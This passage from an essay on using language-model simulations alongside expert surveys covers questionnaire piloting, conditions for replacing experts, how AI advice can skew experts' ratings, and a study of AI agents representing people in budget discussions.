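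*Informing AI Policy Assessment* suggests a similar way to combine people and models. Experts first remove unworkable measures, and the algorithm then searches for sets of the remaining measures that reduce harm, ignoring cost. Experts estimate what these sets would cost, and the public votes on them. The simulation proposes options and people make all the decisions, which seems the right division of labour.

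A second use is piloting a questionnaire. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* recommends using models to find ambiguous questions and to estimate how large a sample the real survey needs. Checking for ambiguous questions this way is sensible. A trial run of the Canadian study would have shown that a plain question about support might not separate the policies, while there was still time to add budgets or prices.

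Using simulated ratings to choose a survey's sample size is risky because simulated answers vary too little. The sample size needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the answers. A researcher who planned a survey from the spread of ratings in Mueller and colleagues' simulated Delphi panel would recruit about one-sixth of the experts needed.

Simulated ratings can also help find options on which experts might disagree. If an option's rating changes a lot with the model, the wording or the persona, it makes sense to ask experts about that option first. But agreement among agents is not a reason to skip the experts, because models mostly agreed with one another even on the propositions that divided economists most.

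### When a model can replace an expert survey

*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* also proposes two conditions for doing without experts altogether. First, there must be strong theory or real-world evidence that the quantity matters for the outcome under study. Second, researchers must be unable to survey the experts now, though they could have done so earlier.

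The test comes from a study of the mass layoffs in US federal agencies in 2025. The question was whether agencies that people saw as liberal were more likely to lose staff. By the time anyone could run a survey, the layoffs had begun and would have coloured the experts' answers. Language models released before the layoffs could not know about them. Three open-weight models compared every pair of 123 agencies, and a standard method for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the results into scores. It assumes that

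log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = λᵢ − λⱼ,

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the scores of agencies i and j. The scores had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with ratings from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. Other researchers had published those ratings in 2018, so some of the match may be recall.

The test requires a theory because a researcher who keeps rewording prompts will eventually find some score that predicts the outcome. It also requires that someone could have surveyed the experts beforehand, because otherwise the training text probably contains too little about their views for the models to draw on.

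A new policy option fails the second part of the test. Experts are usually available to rate it, and they held no earlier views that a model could recover. The test would allow a narrower use, which is to estimate what experts thought before an event changed their views. If a serious AI accident happened and a ministry wanted to know what economists had thought of compulsory insurance beforehand, their current answers would reflect the accident. A model trained before the accident could estimate their previous opinion, as long as they had already discussed the idea widely. An emergency that leaves no time for a survey could also count as a gap. Neither part of the test requires evidence that the model is accurate, so researchers should add a third condition that the model performs well on held-out options from the same field.

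### When AI shapes the human ratings

So far, the human ratings have served as a fixed standard, but experts also use AI. In an Anthropic trial, 50 practitioners chose the option an AI agent leaned toward 86% of the time, even though the lean was random. The agent's good judgement therefore cannot explain the match. Some of the agreement would have occurred by chance, since people who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time if there were only two choices.

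This matters for every comparison with human experts. Suppose that experts would rate an option T on their own, that the agents give it f, and that the experts see f and move a share w of the way towards it. Their recorded rating is then

Y = (1 − w)T + wf,

and the measured error of the agents is f − Y = (1 − w)(f − T). If the agents rate an option 0.3 points too high and the experts move a third of the way, the measured error is only 0.2. The agents look more accurate than they are, and a correction based on the experts' ratings leaves 0.1 points of the error in place. The experts' own errors also become more alike, so a panel of 50 is equivalent to fewer independent raters than before.

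AI models can influence experts' ratings even if the experts never see the simulated ones, because many experts may put the same questions to the same models in their ordinary work. Surveys from before chatbots became common are free of this influence, but models have probably been trained on their results. New surveys avoid that problem, but the experts who answer them are more likely to have been influenced by AI. Researchers can at least collect the experts' ratings before showing them any simulated ones, and ask whether they consulted a model.

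Anthis and colleagues found that people's views changed more when they joined a discussion with AI agents than when an agent took part for them. In their study, 746 US adults tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Participants gave their own preferred budget before and after each process. On average, they moved 15.4 percentage points of the money after joining the discussion and 13.9 points after sending an agent, a statistically significant difference. Some of this movement would have happened without any AI, because people rarely give exactly the same figures twice.

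The table shows how the participants rated the three processes. The last column shows how much of the gap between the single model and direct participation the agents closed.

| Measure | Single model | Represented by an agent | Taking part | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, direct comparison (out of 10) | 6.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire (standardised) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
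| Satisfaction during the process (standardised) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure (standardised) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Anthis and colleagues emphasise the 68%, which is the best of the three satisfaction results. The fairness result is stronger, since the difference between being represented by an agent and taking part was not statistically significant. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but 80% were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating such a system.

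In 5,947 discussions between agents, researchers varied the instructions at random and measured how close the final budget came to the one each agent was arguing for. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. Whether an agent relied on structured logic or personal stories made no significant difference. If a simulated panel discusses options before rating them, the same factors could affect its ratings, which may then depend partly on which agent speaks last. In PolicyCast, merely mentioning an action made agents much more likely to adopt it.

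The participants in this study knew that an agent was speaking for them and had told it what they wanted. An expert whose survey answers become a digital twin usually has no such control, and may never learn that a ministry has counted the twin's rating as expert opinion. Researchers could ask experts for permission, show them their twin's ratings and let them overrule any they disagree with. This would take each expert a few minutes and show researchers where the twin is wrong.
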